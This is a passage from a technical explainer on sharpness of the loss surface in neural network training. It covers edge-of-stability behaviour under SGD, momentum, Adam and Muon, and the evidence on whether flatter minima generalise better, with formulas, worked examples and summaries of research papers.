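Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating three claims as one: that something pushes training toward flatness, that sharpness has an upper limit, and that sharpness falls over the run. The two-weight network can show how these claims differ when training starts at $a=2$ and $b=0$, again with a target of 1 and no label noise.

| Method | Stability threshold | Sharpness at the start | Sharpness at the solution |
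|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | none | 4.24 | 4.47 |
| Gradient descent, $\eta=0.1$ | 20 | 4.24 | 4.42 |
| Gradient descent, $\eta=0.3$ | 6.7 | 4.24 | 4.14 |

Finite steps lead both gradient descent runs to flatter solutions than gradient flow finds. At $\eta = 0.1$, sharpness still rises, but less than under gradient flow, while at $\eta = 0.3$ it falls. The stability limit doesn't cause this effect, because sharpness stays below it in both runs.

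The same distinction applies to comparisons of batch size. Suppose two runs start with a sharpness of 5, and the small-batch run ends at 20 while the large-batch run ends at 100. We could fairly say that small minibatches favour flatter minima, even though both runs moved toward sharper regions. Even if there is a ceiling on sharpness, sharpness can still rise until it reaches that ceiling. Testing whether minibatch training lowers sharpness requires measuring it throughout the run.

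## What does sharpness do under minibatch training, momentum and Adam?

Minibatch training usually raises sharpness from its starting value, as full-batch training does, but the rise stops at a lower level, and smaller minibatches stop it sooner. Momentum raises or lowers this limit depending on the batch size. Adam limits a rescaled version of sharpness, so ordinary sharpness can keep rising after training reaches Adam's stability limit.

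### The rise and the peak under SGD

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018), in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalues during SGD training. Their networks included a small convolutional network and a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, and a recurrent network trained on text. Sharpness grew over the first few passes through the data, peaked, and then levelled off or declined. Larger steps and smaller minibatches made the peak lower and earlier. More momentum also lowered it.

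In the small convolutional network, doubling the part of the SGD step along the sharpest direction raised the loss by 2.1% on average, while halving it lowered the loss by about 2%. The actual step was therefore close to the length at which moving along that direction stops reducing the loss.

To see how this movement affects sharpness, they trained the same network for four epochs and then continued training it in different ways. When they removed the part of each step along the top eigenvector, the network reached a similar loss to ordinary SGD but entered a sharper region. When they kept only that part, the sharpness fell but the loss rose. Self-stabilization would explain both results, because under self-stabilization, movement along the top eigenvector reduces sharpness.

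In a related experiment on the ResNet-32, they made the step size 100 times smaller along the 20 sharpest directions and left it unchanged elsewhere. Sharpness peaked at about 8,000, compared with about 150 for ordinary SGD. Both peaks were below the full-batch threshold, which is 200 at their step size of 0.01 and 20,000 along directions where the step size is 100 times smaller.

Cohen and colleagues also ran SGD for their 2021 paper, but were more cautious about it than about full-batch training. They found that sharpness "does not flatline at any value during SGD", although step size and batch size strongly influence its path (quoted in Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024, *Edge of Stochastic Stability*). They suspected that SGD has its own edge of stability, described by some quantity other than full-batch sharpness.

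Under minibatch SGD, the full-batch threshold is still an approximate upper limit on sharpness. On a quadratic, minibatch noise averages to zero, so the average of many SGD runs follows the path of full-batch gradient descent and diverges if gradient descent does. But SGD can also become unstable below the threshold, because individual runs can spread out even while their average converges.

### Batch sharpness

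Andreyev and Beneventano proposed a measure of curvature that uses the same minibatches as the steps. Let $g_b$ and $H_b$ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a random minibatch $b$. Then

$$\text{batch sharpness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_b\!\left[g_b^\top H_b\, g_b\right]}{\mathbb{E}_b\!\left[\|g_b\|^2\right]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_b$ is the average over minibatches. To see why $2/\eta$ matters here, consider how one step changes the loss on the minibatch that produced it. To second order, the change is

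$$-\eta\|g_b\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_b^\top H_b\, g_b.$$

When batch sharpness equals $2/\eta$, an SGD step leaves the loss on its own minibatch unchanged on average. Above that value, SGD overshoots enough to raise that loss on average.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a ResNet-14 with squared loss, mostly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. Batch sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed near that value at every batch size they tried. Full-batch sharpness stopped rising at the same time but at a lower level, and smaller minibatches lowered that level further. They call this regime the edge of stochastic stability.

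#### Changing the settings during training

They also changed the step size or batch size partway through training on 32,000 images. Raising the step size or reducing the batch size made the loss spike, and batch sharpness then settled near $2/\eta$ again. Full-batch sharpness was below the threshold before and after the change, so it doesn't explain the spike. Changing the batch size is an especially clean test because it doesn't alter the full-batch loss surface.

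Lowering the step size or enlarging the minibatches restarted progressive sharpening. But after a cut in step size, full-batch sharpness settled at a lower level than in a run that used the smaller step size from the start. So its final value depends on the history of the run as well as the current settings.

#### Oscillation from noise alone

SGD with a fixed step size keeps oscillating even on a gentle parabola, because the minibatch gradients differ. Oscillation alone is therefore not a sign that curvature is limiting training. Even finding some quantity at $2/\eta$ can be misleading. The expected change in the full-batch loss over one step is approximately

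$$-\eta\|\nabla L\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}_b\!\left[g_b^\top H g_b\right].$$

If the loss has stopped falling, its expected change per step must be near zero, so the ratio $\mathbb{E}_b[g_b^\top H g_b]/\|\nabla L\|^2$ must be about $2/\eta$ no matter how flat the loss surface is.

Changing the settings distinguishes the two kinds of oscillation. On a stable parabola, a somewhat larger step size only widens the oscillation, which soon settles again. In the networks, the same kind of change caused a catapult if batch sharpness had already reached $2/\eta$, but not if it was lower.

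Andreyev and Beneventano also prove that if batch sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$ by a margin proportional to $\eta$, the mean squared minibatch gradient grows exponentially on the local quadratic approximation. This can happen even when full-batch sharpness is below $2/\eta$. They don't have a complete theory of why batch sharpness stays at the threshold, and their experiments cover only image classification.

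### Why the two measures differ

Full-batch sharpness is the largest curvature of the average loss, and averaging can dilute curvature that comes from only a few examples. Suppose ten examples have perpendicular output gradients, each with squared length 100, and the model fits them almost perfectly under squared loss. A step that uses one example moves along that example's output gradient, where its own loss has curvature 100. The average loss has curvature only 10 in that direction, because the other nine examples contribute nothing. Batch sharpness with one-example batches is therefore 100, while full-batch sharpness is 10. If all ten output gradients were identical, both would be 100.

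Larger minibatches reduce the difference because each one resembles the full dataset more closely. The one-weight problem from Wu, Ma and E's stability argument shows this numerically. At its uneven solution, the two examples have curvatures 0.2 and 3.8. The values in the table hold if SGD draws the examples in each minibatch independently.

| Batch size | Batch sharpness at the uneven solution | Full-batch sharpness |
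|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.79 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 16 | 2.19 | 2 |
| 64 | 2.05 | 2 |

At the even solution, both measures equal 2 for every batch size. With $\eta = 0.7$ the threshold $2/\eta$ is 2.86, so batch sharpness correctly identifies the even solution as the one where single-example SGD can settle. The test isn't exact, because at the uneven solution batch sharpness crosses $2/\eta$ at a step size of 0.53, while the mean squared displacement starts to grow at 0.55.

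At fixed weights, the gap in the table is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size. Andreyev and Beneventano found no such simple relationship across their trained networks, because batch size also affects which weights training reaches. Full-batch sharpness rose quickly with batch size up to a critical batch size that depended on the step size, then approached the level of full-batch training.

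Batch sharpness can also be lower than full-batch sharpness, because it measures curvature along the minibatch gradients, which need not point in the sharpest direction. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order of the two can reverse as minibatches grow. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* gives an example with minibatches of 100, where batch sharpness was about 183 and full-batch sharpness about 200.

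These two papers use a slightly different definition: they compute $g_b^\top H_b g_b/\|g_b\|^2$ for each minibatch and then average the ratios, which gives minibatches with large gradients no extra weight. In the one-weight problem, this version equals 2 at both solutions and at every batch size, so it can't be used to distinguish the two solutions. Both versions settle near $2/\eta$ in many network experiments, but their values are not interchangeable.

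### How gradient noise lowers the plateau

In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis explain the lower plateau by adding minibatch noise to the self-stabilization equations. As before, let $x$ be the displacement along the top eigenvector and $y$ the amount by which full-batch sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Let $\alpha$ be the rate of progressive sharpening and $\beta$ the strength of the force that lowers sharpness. With noise $\zeta_t$ along the top eigenvector, the displacement obeys

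$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta y_t)x_t - \eta\zeta_t.$$

The noise averages to zero, so it doesn't change the expected rate of progressive sharpening. But it increases $x^2$, which sets the strength of the force that lowers sharpness. As in full-batch training, the two forces balance when

$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}.$$

In full-batch training, only instability can produce an oscillation of this size, so sharpness has to reach $2/\eta$ first. Under SGD, minibatch noise causes part of the oscillation, so the two forces can balance at a lower sharpness.

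To find that level, let $\sigma_u^2$ be the variance of $\zeta_t$. If the mean squared displacement is steady and $x$ and $y$ are nearly uncorrelated, then

$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] \approx (1+\eta\bar y)^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2] + \eta^2\sigma_u^2,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of $y$. Dropping the small term in $\bar y^2$ and substituting $2\alpha/\beta$ for $\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ gives

$$\bar y = -\frac{\eta\beta\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha}.$$

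The size of this shift is the stochastic sharpness gap. With the earlier values $\eta=0.01$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=10{,}000$, and an assumed $\sigma_u^2=0.1$, the gap is 5, so full-batch sharpness settles near 195 instead of 200. Quadrupling the minibatch size cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which reduces the gap to 1.25.

#### Tests of the formula

Liao and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss and $\eta=0.01$, which puts the full-batch threshold at 200.

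| Network | Final sharpness, minibatches of 50 | Final sharpness, full batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | 190.8 | 207.8 |
| Convolutional | about 131 | about 202 |

In the tanh network, the gap between SGD and full-batch training scaled as the batch size to the power $-1.27$, fairly close to the predicted $-1$. The noise variance along the top eigenvector scaled with a similar power, $-1.21$. The product $\beta\sigma_u^2$, rescaled to match the gap at a batch size of 50, also followed the gap across batch sizes.

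These results support the predicted effect of batch size but don't test the size of the gap. Testing that would require measuring $\alpha$ on the constrained path around which the weights oscillate. Liao and colleagues instead measured $\alpha$ at the SGD weights, where it was often negative. With a negative $\alpha$, the formula would put the plateau above the threshold.

The effect of step size is less clear. The formula contains a factor of $\eta$, but the measured gap was smaller at larger step sizes, falling from 4.27 at $\eta=0.005$ to 2.29 at $\eta=0.02$ with minibatches of 200. Liao and colleagues suggest that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change with step size because training settles in a different region. This is plausible, but if so, the formula can't predict the effect of step size without new measurements of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

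Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD using minibatches of 16 with gradient descent plus several kinds of artificial noise. SGD kept sharpness well below $2/\eta$, and so did randomly reweighting the examples at each step of gradient descent, which changes the Hessian as well as the gradient. Adding Gaussian noise only to the gradient did not keep sharpness that low.

The gap formula depends only on gradient noise, so it predicts a lower plateau in both cases if the noise along the top eigenvector is strong enough. The experiment used two versions of Gaussian noise, one equally strong in every direction and one that ignored correlations between weights. Neither necessarily had the same variance as SGD along the top eigenvector, so the experiment doesn't refute the formula. A decisive test would match SGD's variance in that direction while keeping the Hessian fixed.

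### Does SGD raise or lower sharpness?

In most of these runs, SGD raised sharpness above its starting value but also limited the increase. In the squared-loss experiments of Liao and colleagues, sharpness rose early in training at every batch size, but it stopped rising sooner with smaller minibatches.

SGD can lower sharpness if the run starts above the limit set by its step size and batch size. Raising the step size or shrinking the minibatches partway through training has the same effect, because both lower that limit. Andreyev and Beneventano also note that SGD often shows no clear period of progressive sharpening. At a large step size or small batch size, the starting sharpness may already be close to the limit.

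Sharpness can also fall later in training. In Andreyev and Beneventano's experiments, full-batch sharpness either stayed level or fell once batch sharpness had reached $2/\eta$. Jastrzębski and colleagues saw sharpness decline steadily after its peak in some runs. But minibatch noise doesn't always cause a late decline. When Liao and colleagues trained their convolutional network with cross-entropy, sharpness peaked at roughly 85 to 105 and then fell to between 14 and 18, whether they used small minibatches or the full dataset. It never came near the threshold of 200, so the stochastic sharpness gap did not contribute to this fall.

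### Momentum

Let $\beta_1$ be the decay factor that momentum applies to past gradients, to distinguish it from $\beta$ in the gap formula. The standard update is

$$v_{t+1} = \beta_1 v_t + \nabla L(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta v_{t+1}.$$

On a parabola with curvature $S$, this becomes

$$x_{t+1} = (1+\beta_1-\eta S)x_t - \beta_1x_{t-1}.$$

At the stability limit, the displacement switches sign at every step without growing or shrinking. Setting $x_{t+1}=x_{t-1}=-x_t$ gives

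$$S = \frac{2+2\beta_1}{\eta}.$$

With $\beta_1=0.9$, the full-batch threshold is $3.8/\eta$, almost twice the threshold without momentum. Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that sharpness rises to this level in full-batch training. Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient at a point further ahead, has a threshold of $(2+2\beta_1)/(\eta(1+2\beta_1))$, or about $1.36/\eta$ at the same $\beta_1$.

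With small minibatches, momentum instead lowers the level at which batch sharpness settles. Andreyev and colleagues found that this level was near $2(1-\beta_1)/\eta$ for both kinds of momentum. With $\beta_1=0.9$ this is $0.2/\eta$, a tenth of the level for SGD without momentum. With large minibatches, batch sharpness approached the full-batch threshold. On their set of 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, "small" meant at most 16 examples, and they say much practical training on CIFAR-10 uses batch sizes in the wide range between the small-batch and large-batch limits.

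#### Why batch size reverses the effect

In full-batch training near the threshold, the gradient changes sign at every step, so successive gradients partly cancel in the momentum. Random errors in minibatch gradients don't cancel as regularly. Each error continues to affect later steps, with a total weight of $1/(1-\beta_1)$, so momentum makes the noise act as if the step size were $\eta/(1-\beta_1)$.

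For a single weight near an exact fit, Andreyev and colleagues derive the largest stable step size. If the minibatch curvature has mean $a$ and variance $s_B^2$, it satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\eta_{\max}} = \frac{a}{2(1+\beta_1)} + \frac{s_B^2}{2a(1-\beta_1)}.$$

The first term is the full-batch limit, and the second comes from variation between minibatches. More momentum shrinks the first and enlarges the second. At the uneven solution of the one-weight problem, $a=2$, and $s_B^2=3.24$ with one example per step.

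| Training | Largest stable step size, no momentum | Largest stable step size, $\beta_1=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| One example per step | 0.55 | 0.12 |

In network experiments with minibatches of four, training with momentum of 0.9 at $\eta=0.001$ reached about the same final full-batch sharpness as ordinary SGD at $\eta=0.01$. The weights followed different paths, so the effective step size predicts the sharpness limit but not the particular solution. With minibatches of 16, raising $\beta_1$ from 0.9 to 0.95 partway through training caused a loss spike, as expected if more momentum lowers the sharpness limit.

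This also helps explain why momentum lowered the sharpness peak in Jastrzębski and colleagues' experiments but raised the plateau in full-batch experiments. The theory for minibatches with momentum is incomplete. Andreyev and colleagues connect momentum to batch sharpness by comparing small-batch momentum with ordinary SGD, but they don't directly prove that batch sharpness determines stability at intermediate batch sizes.

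### Adam and preconditioned sharpness

Adam combines momentum with a separate adjustment for each weight. It keeps a running average $m_t$ of the gradient and a running average $\nu_t$ of the squared gradient, and updates the weights by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta P_t^{-1}m_t, \qquad P_t = \mathrm{diag}(\sqrt{\nu_t}) + \epsilon I,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The matrix $P_t$ is called the preconditioner. Weights with large recent gradients take smaller steps relative to those gradients.

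If we freeze the preconditioner at $P$ and measure the weights in the rescaled coordinates $z = P^{1/2}w$, Adam becomes ordinary momentum and the Hessian becomes $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$. The top eigenvalue of this matrix is the preconditioned sharpness.

To find its threshold, we have to account for Adam's version of momentum, which multiplies each new gradient by $1-\beta_1$:

$$m_t = \beta_1m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t.$$

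This is the same as standard momentum with step size $\eta(1-\beta_1)$. Replacing $\eta$ in the earlier threshold gives

$$\frac{2+2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\eta} = \frac{3.8}{0.1\,\eta} = \frac{38}{\eta}$$

at the usual $\beta_1=0.9$.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, tested whether this threshold also applies when the preconditioner keeps changing. They trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam, and the preconditioned sharpness rose to about $38/\eta$ and stayed there. The result held across step sizes, and changing $\beta_1$ moved the plateau to the new threshold. They found similar plateaus in convolutional networks and in eight variants of adaptive training. At extremely small step sizes, preconditioned sharpness sometimes levelled off before reaching the threshold.

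#### Why ordinary sharpness can keep rising

Adam can restore stability by changing its preconditioner instead of moving to a flatter region. Suppose one weight has curvature 1,000 and its entry in $P$ is 0.02. Its preconditioned curvature is $1{,}000/0.02 = 50{,}000$, above the threshold of 38,000 for $\eta=0.001$. The weight starts to oscillate, and the resulting large gradients increase its entry in $P$. Once that entry reaches 0.04, the preconditioned curvature is 25,000 and the oscillation dies down, although the ordinary curvature is still 1,000.

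In full-batch runs with a small step size, Cohen and colleagues observed this cycle repeatedly. Ordinary sharpness kept growing while preconditioned sharpness stayed near its limit. With the preconditioner frozen, ordinary sharpness mostly stopped growing once training reached the edge of stability. At a larger step size, real Adam sometimes recovered by moving to a region where both measures were lower, as in a catapult.

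Adam therefore doesn't always reach a sharper solution than gradient descent with momentum. In these experiments, Adam's solution was sharper when both methods took about the same number of steps to finish training, but a slow momentum run could end at a sharper solution than a fast Adam run. Adam also found sharper solutions when its running average of squared gradients had a shorter memory, which lets the preconditioner adapt faster.

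#### Adam with minibatches

Minibatches affect preconditioned sharpness under Adam much as they affect ordinary sharpness under SGD. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at three batch sizes. At the largest batch size, preconditioned sharpness almost reached the full-batch threshold. It was lower with smaller batches and larger step sizes.

They also trained Transformers to translate English into German, gradually raising the step size over the first 40,000 steps. With minibatches of 10,240, preconditioned sharpness rose to the threshold and then fell with it as the step size grew. With minibatches of 1,024, it behaved similarly but stayed a little lower. This warmup therefore lowered preconditioned sharpness in these runs, as expected from Damian and colleagues' account of small, repeated instabilities.

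### Methods that measure steps differently

Ordinary gradient descent and Adam limit different kinds of sharpness because they measure the length of a step differently. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, turn this into a general definition. Given a norm $\|\cdot\|$, which is a rule for measuring length, each step minimizes

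$$\langle\nabla L(w_t), d\rangle + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|d\|^2$$

over possible displacements $d$. The matching measure of curvature is the generalized sharpness,

$$\max_{\|d\|=1} d^\top H(w)\,d.$$

With the usual Euclidean length, this is the top Hessian eigenvalue. With a norm that weights each coordinate by a preconditioner, it is the preconditioned sharpness. If the length of a step is the largest change in any single weight, gradient descent moves every weight by the same amount, $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. The sign of each entry sets the direction for its weight.

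In this last case, ordinary and generalized sharpness can differ greatly. If a loss has curvature 2 in every direction and a million weights, its ordinary sharpness is 2. A step that changes every weight by 1 has length 1 under the new rule, but the curvature term $d^\top Hd$ is 2 million. This method becomes unstable when 2 million exceeds $2/\eta$, even though the ordinary sharpness may be far below that threshold.

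Islamov and colleagues trained several kinds of network with full batches and different norms. Generalized sharpness rose to $2/\eta$ and then hovered at or slightly above it. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, ordinary sharpness stayed far below $2/\eta$ for spectral descent and for a method based on gradient signs. The generalized sharpness values are estimates, because finding the exact maximum is intractable for some norms, and a search that misses the sharpest direction gives too low a value.

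Islamov and colleagues' theory covers less than the theory for ordinary gradient descent. On a quadratic with only positive curvatures, they prove convergence when generalized sharpness is below $2/\eta$. Above that threshold, they prove divergence only from specially chosen starting points, although in an experiment with a convolutional network, gradient descent on the local quadratic diverged without a special start. Some methods also began to oscillate before generalized sharpness reached the threshold, and they do not explain why.

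Spectral descent is closely related to Muon, an increasingly popular optimizer for training language models. Muon replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix that has nearly equal strength in all the directions the gradient uses. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) derived a preconditioner for Muon and found that training on CIFAR-10 remained stable above the threshold that limits Adam. This suggests that preconditioned sharpness is the wrong stability measure for Muon, and they leave Muon's exact stability limit open.

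### Measurements in language models

Kalra and colleagues found both rising critical sharpness and edge-of-stability behavior in OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their measurements covered pre-training and the mid-training stage that follows. Critical sharpness measures curvature only along the update step, so this result shows that such curvature can limit training at this scale, but not that the top Hessian eigenvalue settles at a particular value.

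Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, trained language models with 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion parameters. They used Muon without momentum to isolate the effect of its matrix transformation. Generalized sharpness, rescaled for the size of the gradient, levelled off near $2/\eta$ in the runs where they measured it.

Other signs of the edge of stability did not appear together as they do on a parabola, where a curvature of $2/\eta$ both keeps the loss constant and makes each step exactly reverse the last. In the 130-million-parameter model, the curvature along Muon's steps reached its threshold, where the expected loss stops falling, before generalized sharpness reached its own. Consecutive steps were also far from exact reversals in both the 130-million and 1-billion-parameter models.

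Consecutive steps reverse less clearly in minibatch training partly because different minibatches produce different step directions, and random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. Chen and colleagues checked this in a tiny Transformer by comparing steps from different minibatches at the same weights with steps taken one after another. Steps from the same weights were slightly aligned, while consecutive steps pointed slightly against each other, so minibatch variation obscured much of the reversal but didn't remove it. With larger minibatches, consecutive steps came closer to reversing.

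They also raised the step size partway through training in the two smaller models. The loss could rise at first but end lower when the planned schedule finished, so an immediate rise didn't mean the larger step size was a mistake.

Edge-of-stability behavior may not occur in every language-model run. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cai and colleagues that found signs of it were common but not universal across SGD and Adam settings. Studies also measure sharpness differently, so a plateau in one model and a continuing rise in another do not necessarily conflict.

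## Do flatter solutions generalise better?

Flatter solutions often generalise better within a single training setup, but the pattern weakens or reverses when researchers compare networks across setups. Experiments so far don't show that low curvature itself improves generalisation.

Progressive sharpening is more worrying if high sharpness makes networks perform worse on new data, because ordinary training would then move them toward bad solutions until sharpness reached the stability limit. If it doesn't, sharpness matters mainly because it restricts the step size. Cohen and colleagues did not claim in 2021 that their sharpness measure is linked to generalisation.

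The usual argument for flatness is that new data shift the loss surface slightly. If the minimum of a parabola with curvature 2 moves by 0.1, the loss at the old minimum rises by 0.01. With curvature 200 it rises by 1. This assumes that the size of the shift does not depend on the curvature, but rescaling the weights changes both.

### Rescaling the weights

Dinh and colleagues raised the best-known objection in 2017. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs unchanged, so if its input grows tenfold, its output does too. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 therefore leaves every prediction unchanged.

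The smallest example has a single ReLU unit with incoming weight $a$ and outgoing weight $b$, one training input equal to 1 and a target of 1. While $a$ is positive, the output on that input is $ab$, so under squared loss the sharpness at any solution is $a^2+b^2$, as in the earlier two-weight network. At $a=b=1$ the sharpness is 2. Multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 raises it to $100 + 0.01 = 100.01$. The two networks give the same output on every input, so they generalise equally well, although one is about 50 times sharper.

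Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) note in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* that a defender of flatness can call this construction artificial, because standard training might never produce such a network. In the example, gradient flow keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, so weights that start equal can't end at 10 and 0.1. The construction rules out a law that covers every possible set of weights, but sharpness could still predict generalisation among the networks that training finds.

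Another reply is to measure adaptive sharpness instead, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. For small perturbations around a minimum, this amounts to multiplying the Hessian entry in row $i$ and column $j$ by $|w_i||w_j|$ before finding the top eigenvalue. In the example, the output gradient $(b, a)$ becomes $(ab, ab) = (1, 1)$, and the adaptive sharpness is 2 for both networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues prove in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that adaptive sharpness stays the same under every rescaling of individual weights that leaves the network's function unchanged.

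With cross-entropy loss, it still falls, like ordinary sharpness, when a network that already classifies every training example correctly becomes more confident. One remedy is to normalise the network's scores before measuring it.

A harder problem is that corrected measures can rank the same models differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, $\beta_i = u_iv_i$. With a suitable correction, and a simplifying assumption about the data, sharpness averaged over random perturbations is the sum of the $|\beta_i|$, while worst-case sharpness is the largest $|\beta_i|$. A model with coefficients $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ is then flatter than one with $(0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4)$ by the average measure (1 against 1.6), but sharper by the worst-case measure (1 against 0.4). The best definition of sharpness depends on the data, because the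 average measure is the better guide if the right answer depends on only a few inputs, and the worst-case measure is better if it depends on many.

### Tests of the largest eigenvalue

*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) gave early evidence that flatter solutions do not always generalise better. In an image network trained on CIFAR-100, larger minibatches led to a larger top eigenvalue, as Keskar and colleagues' work would suggest. But networks trained with explicit regularisation generalised better than the unregularised one, even though they tended to have larger eigenvalues.

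Kaur and colleagues tested the link more systematically. They trained networks until they classified 99% of the training images correctly, changed one part of the training procedure at a time, and compared the effect on sharpness with the effect on test accuracy. Most runs used a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and the dropout runs used a small fully connected network on clothing images. (Dropout switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step.)

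| Change | Sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger steps, minibatches of 100, no batch normalisation | falls | rises |
| Larger steps, minibatches of 5,000, no batch normalisation | falls | levels off |
| Larger steps with proportionally larger minibatches, in the small-batch range | falls | stays about the same |
| Dropout of up to 20% of units | falls | rises slightly |
| Very heavy dropout | falls | falls |
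| Adding batch normalisation, large steps | stays about the same | rises |

The two rows do not show that flatness explains the benefit of larger steps. Both have the same fall in sharpness, but only the first has a steady gain in accuracy. It also isn't the case that flatness helps only below some level of sharpness, because Kaur and colleagues found some small-batch networks that were much more accurate than large-batch networks with similar sharpness.

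In the third row, step size and batch size both change, but accuracy depends mainly on their ratio. Minibatches of 100 at $\eta=0.005$ and minibatches of 500 at $\eta = 0.025$ have the same ratio and gave similar accuracy, yet sharpness was lower throughout training at the larger step size. These results concern only the top eigenvalue, and Kaur and colleagues caution that other measures, such as the trace of the Hessian, might predict generalisation better.

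### Tests of corrected measures

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested in 2023 whether adaptive sharpness works better in modern networks. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if sharper networks always have higher test error and $-1$ if they always have lower test error.

- They compared 56 vision Transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation was close to zero or negative.
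- They compared 72 versions of CLIP, a model that learned from images and captions, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness didn't predict ImageNet error. On altered test sets, such as sketches of the same objects, the flatter models did worse.
- They compared 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds. The correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where the error ranged from 45% to 95%.

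They also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), flatter networks had clearly lower test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the measure and $-0.36$ with another.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1 and 2 and test errors of 8% and 9%, while two trained with augmentation have sharpness 3 and 4 and test errors of 5% and 6%. Within each pair, the flatter network has the lower error. But augmentation raises sharpness and lowers error, so the rank correlation between sharpness and error across all four networks is $-0.33$.

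Adaptive sharpness did correlate with the step size in these experiments, which may explain some of the older positive results. When people train ResNets from scratch, larger steps tend to improve generalisation and lower sharpness, so lower sharpness correlates with better generalisation. In fine-tuning, larger steps can damage useful features the model learned earlier, so the flatter models do worse on unfamiliar data.

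Newer work supports the view that sharpness partly reflects what a network has learned. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network still classified all the test points correctly, but two scale-corrected measures of sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. When they randomised labels instead, accuracy fell and sharpness rose far more by at least one of these measures. So high sharpness can come from memorising errors or from correctly learning a fine distinction.

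Larger experiments compared training methods on image networks from ten starting points, using the same initial weights and data order for every method at each starting point. Networks trained with weight decay, augmentation or sharpness-aware minimization often ended up sharper than unregularised networks and generalised better. There were exceptions, and among the unregularised networks flatness still correlated with a smaller gap between training and test performance.

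Networks trained on different amounts of data provide another counterexample. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on small and large parts of the same datasets and compared them on the loss surface of the small part. They estimated the volume of the low-loss region around each network by measuring how far the weights could move in 500 random directions before the loss passed a fixed limit. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained on less data were in larger, flatter regions but were much less accurate on new images. When Fan and colleagues varied the batch size instead, networks in flatter regions were more accurate, as Keskar and colleagues had found.

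Progressive sharpening is stronger on larger datasets. A network trained on more data can therefore sharpen more and also generalise better, so a large rise in sharpness is not a reliable sign of poor generalisation.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Correlations can mislead because step size, batch size and augmentation each affect many things at once. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues proposed in 2020, looks like a more direct test because it tries to find flat solutions on purpose. It aims to minimise the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. To approximate this, each update moves uphill by $\rho$, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

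$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(w_t + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w_t)}{\|\nabla L(w_t)\|}\right).$$

With small minibatches, Kaur and colleagues found that increasing $\rho$ lowered sharpness and raised test accuracy. This shows that SAM helps in that setting. It doesn't show that lower curvature is the reason, because SAM changes other things too. By a second-order expansion, the highest loss within distance $\rho$ is at most about

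$$L(w) + \rho\,\|\nabla L(w)\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 S(w).$$

The last term penalises sharpness, but the middle one penalises steepness. Kaur and colleagues note that the practical algorithm targets a proxy for the middle term. Other analyses have found that, in some simple models, SAM also favours solutions with small weights.

With large minibatches, a larger $\rho$ still lowered sharpness in networks without batch normalisation, but test accuracy stopped improving and sometimes fell slightly. In networks with batch normalisation, SAM improved accuracy at both batch sizes. Low curvature alone therefore seems insufficient to improve accuracy.

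#### Flat networks that only memorise

In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) used SAM to test whether flatness can cause generalisation in grokking. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples, does little better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly learns the general rule. Harwani trained small Transformers to add numbers modulo 97 or 113, with five random seeds per setting.

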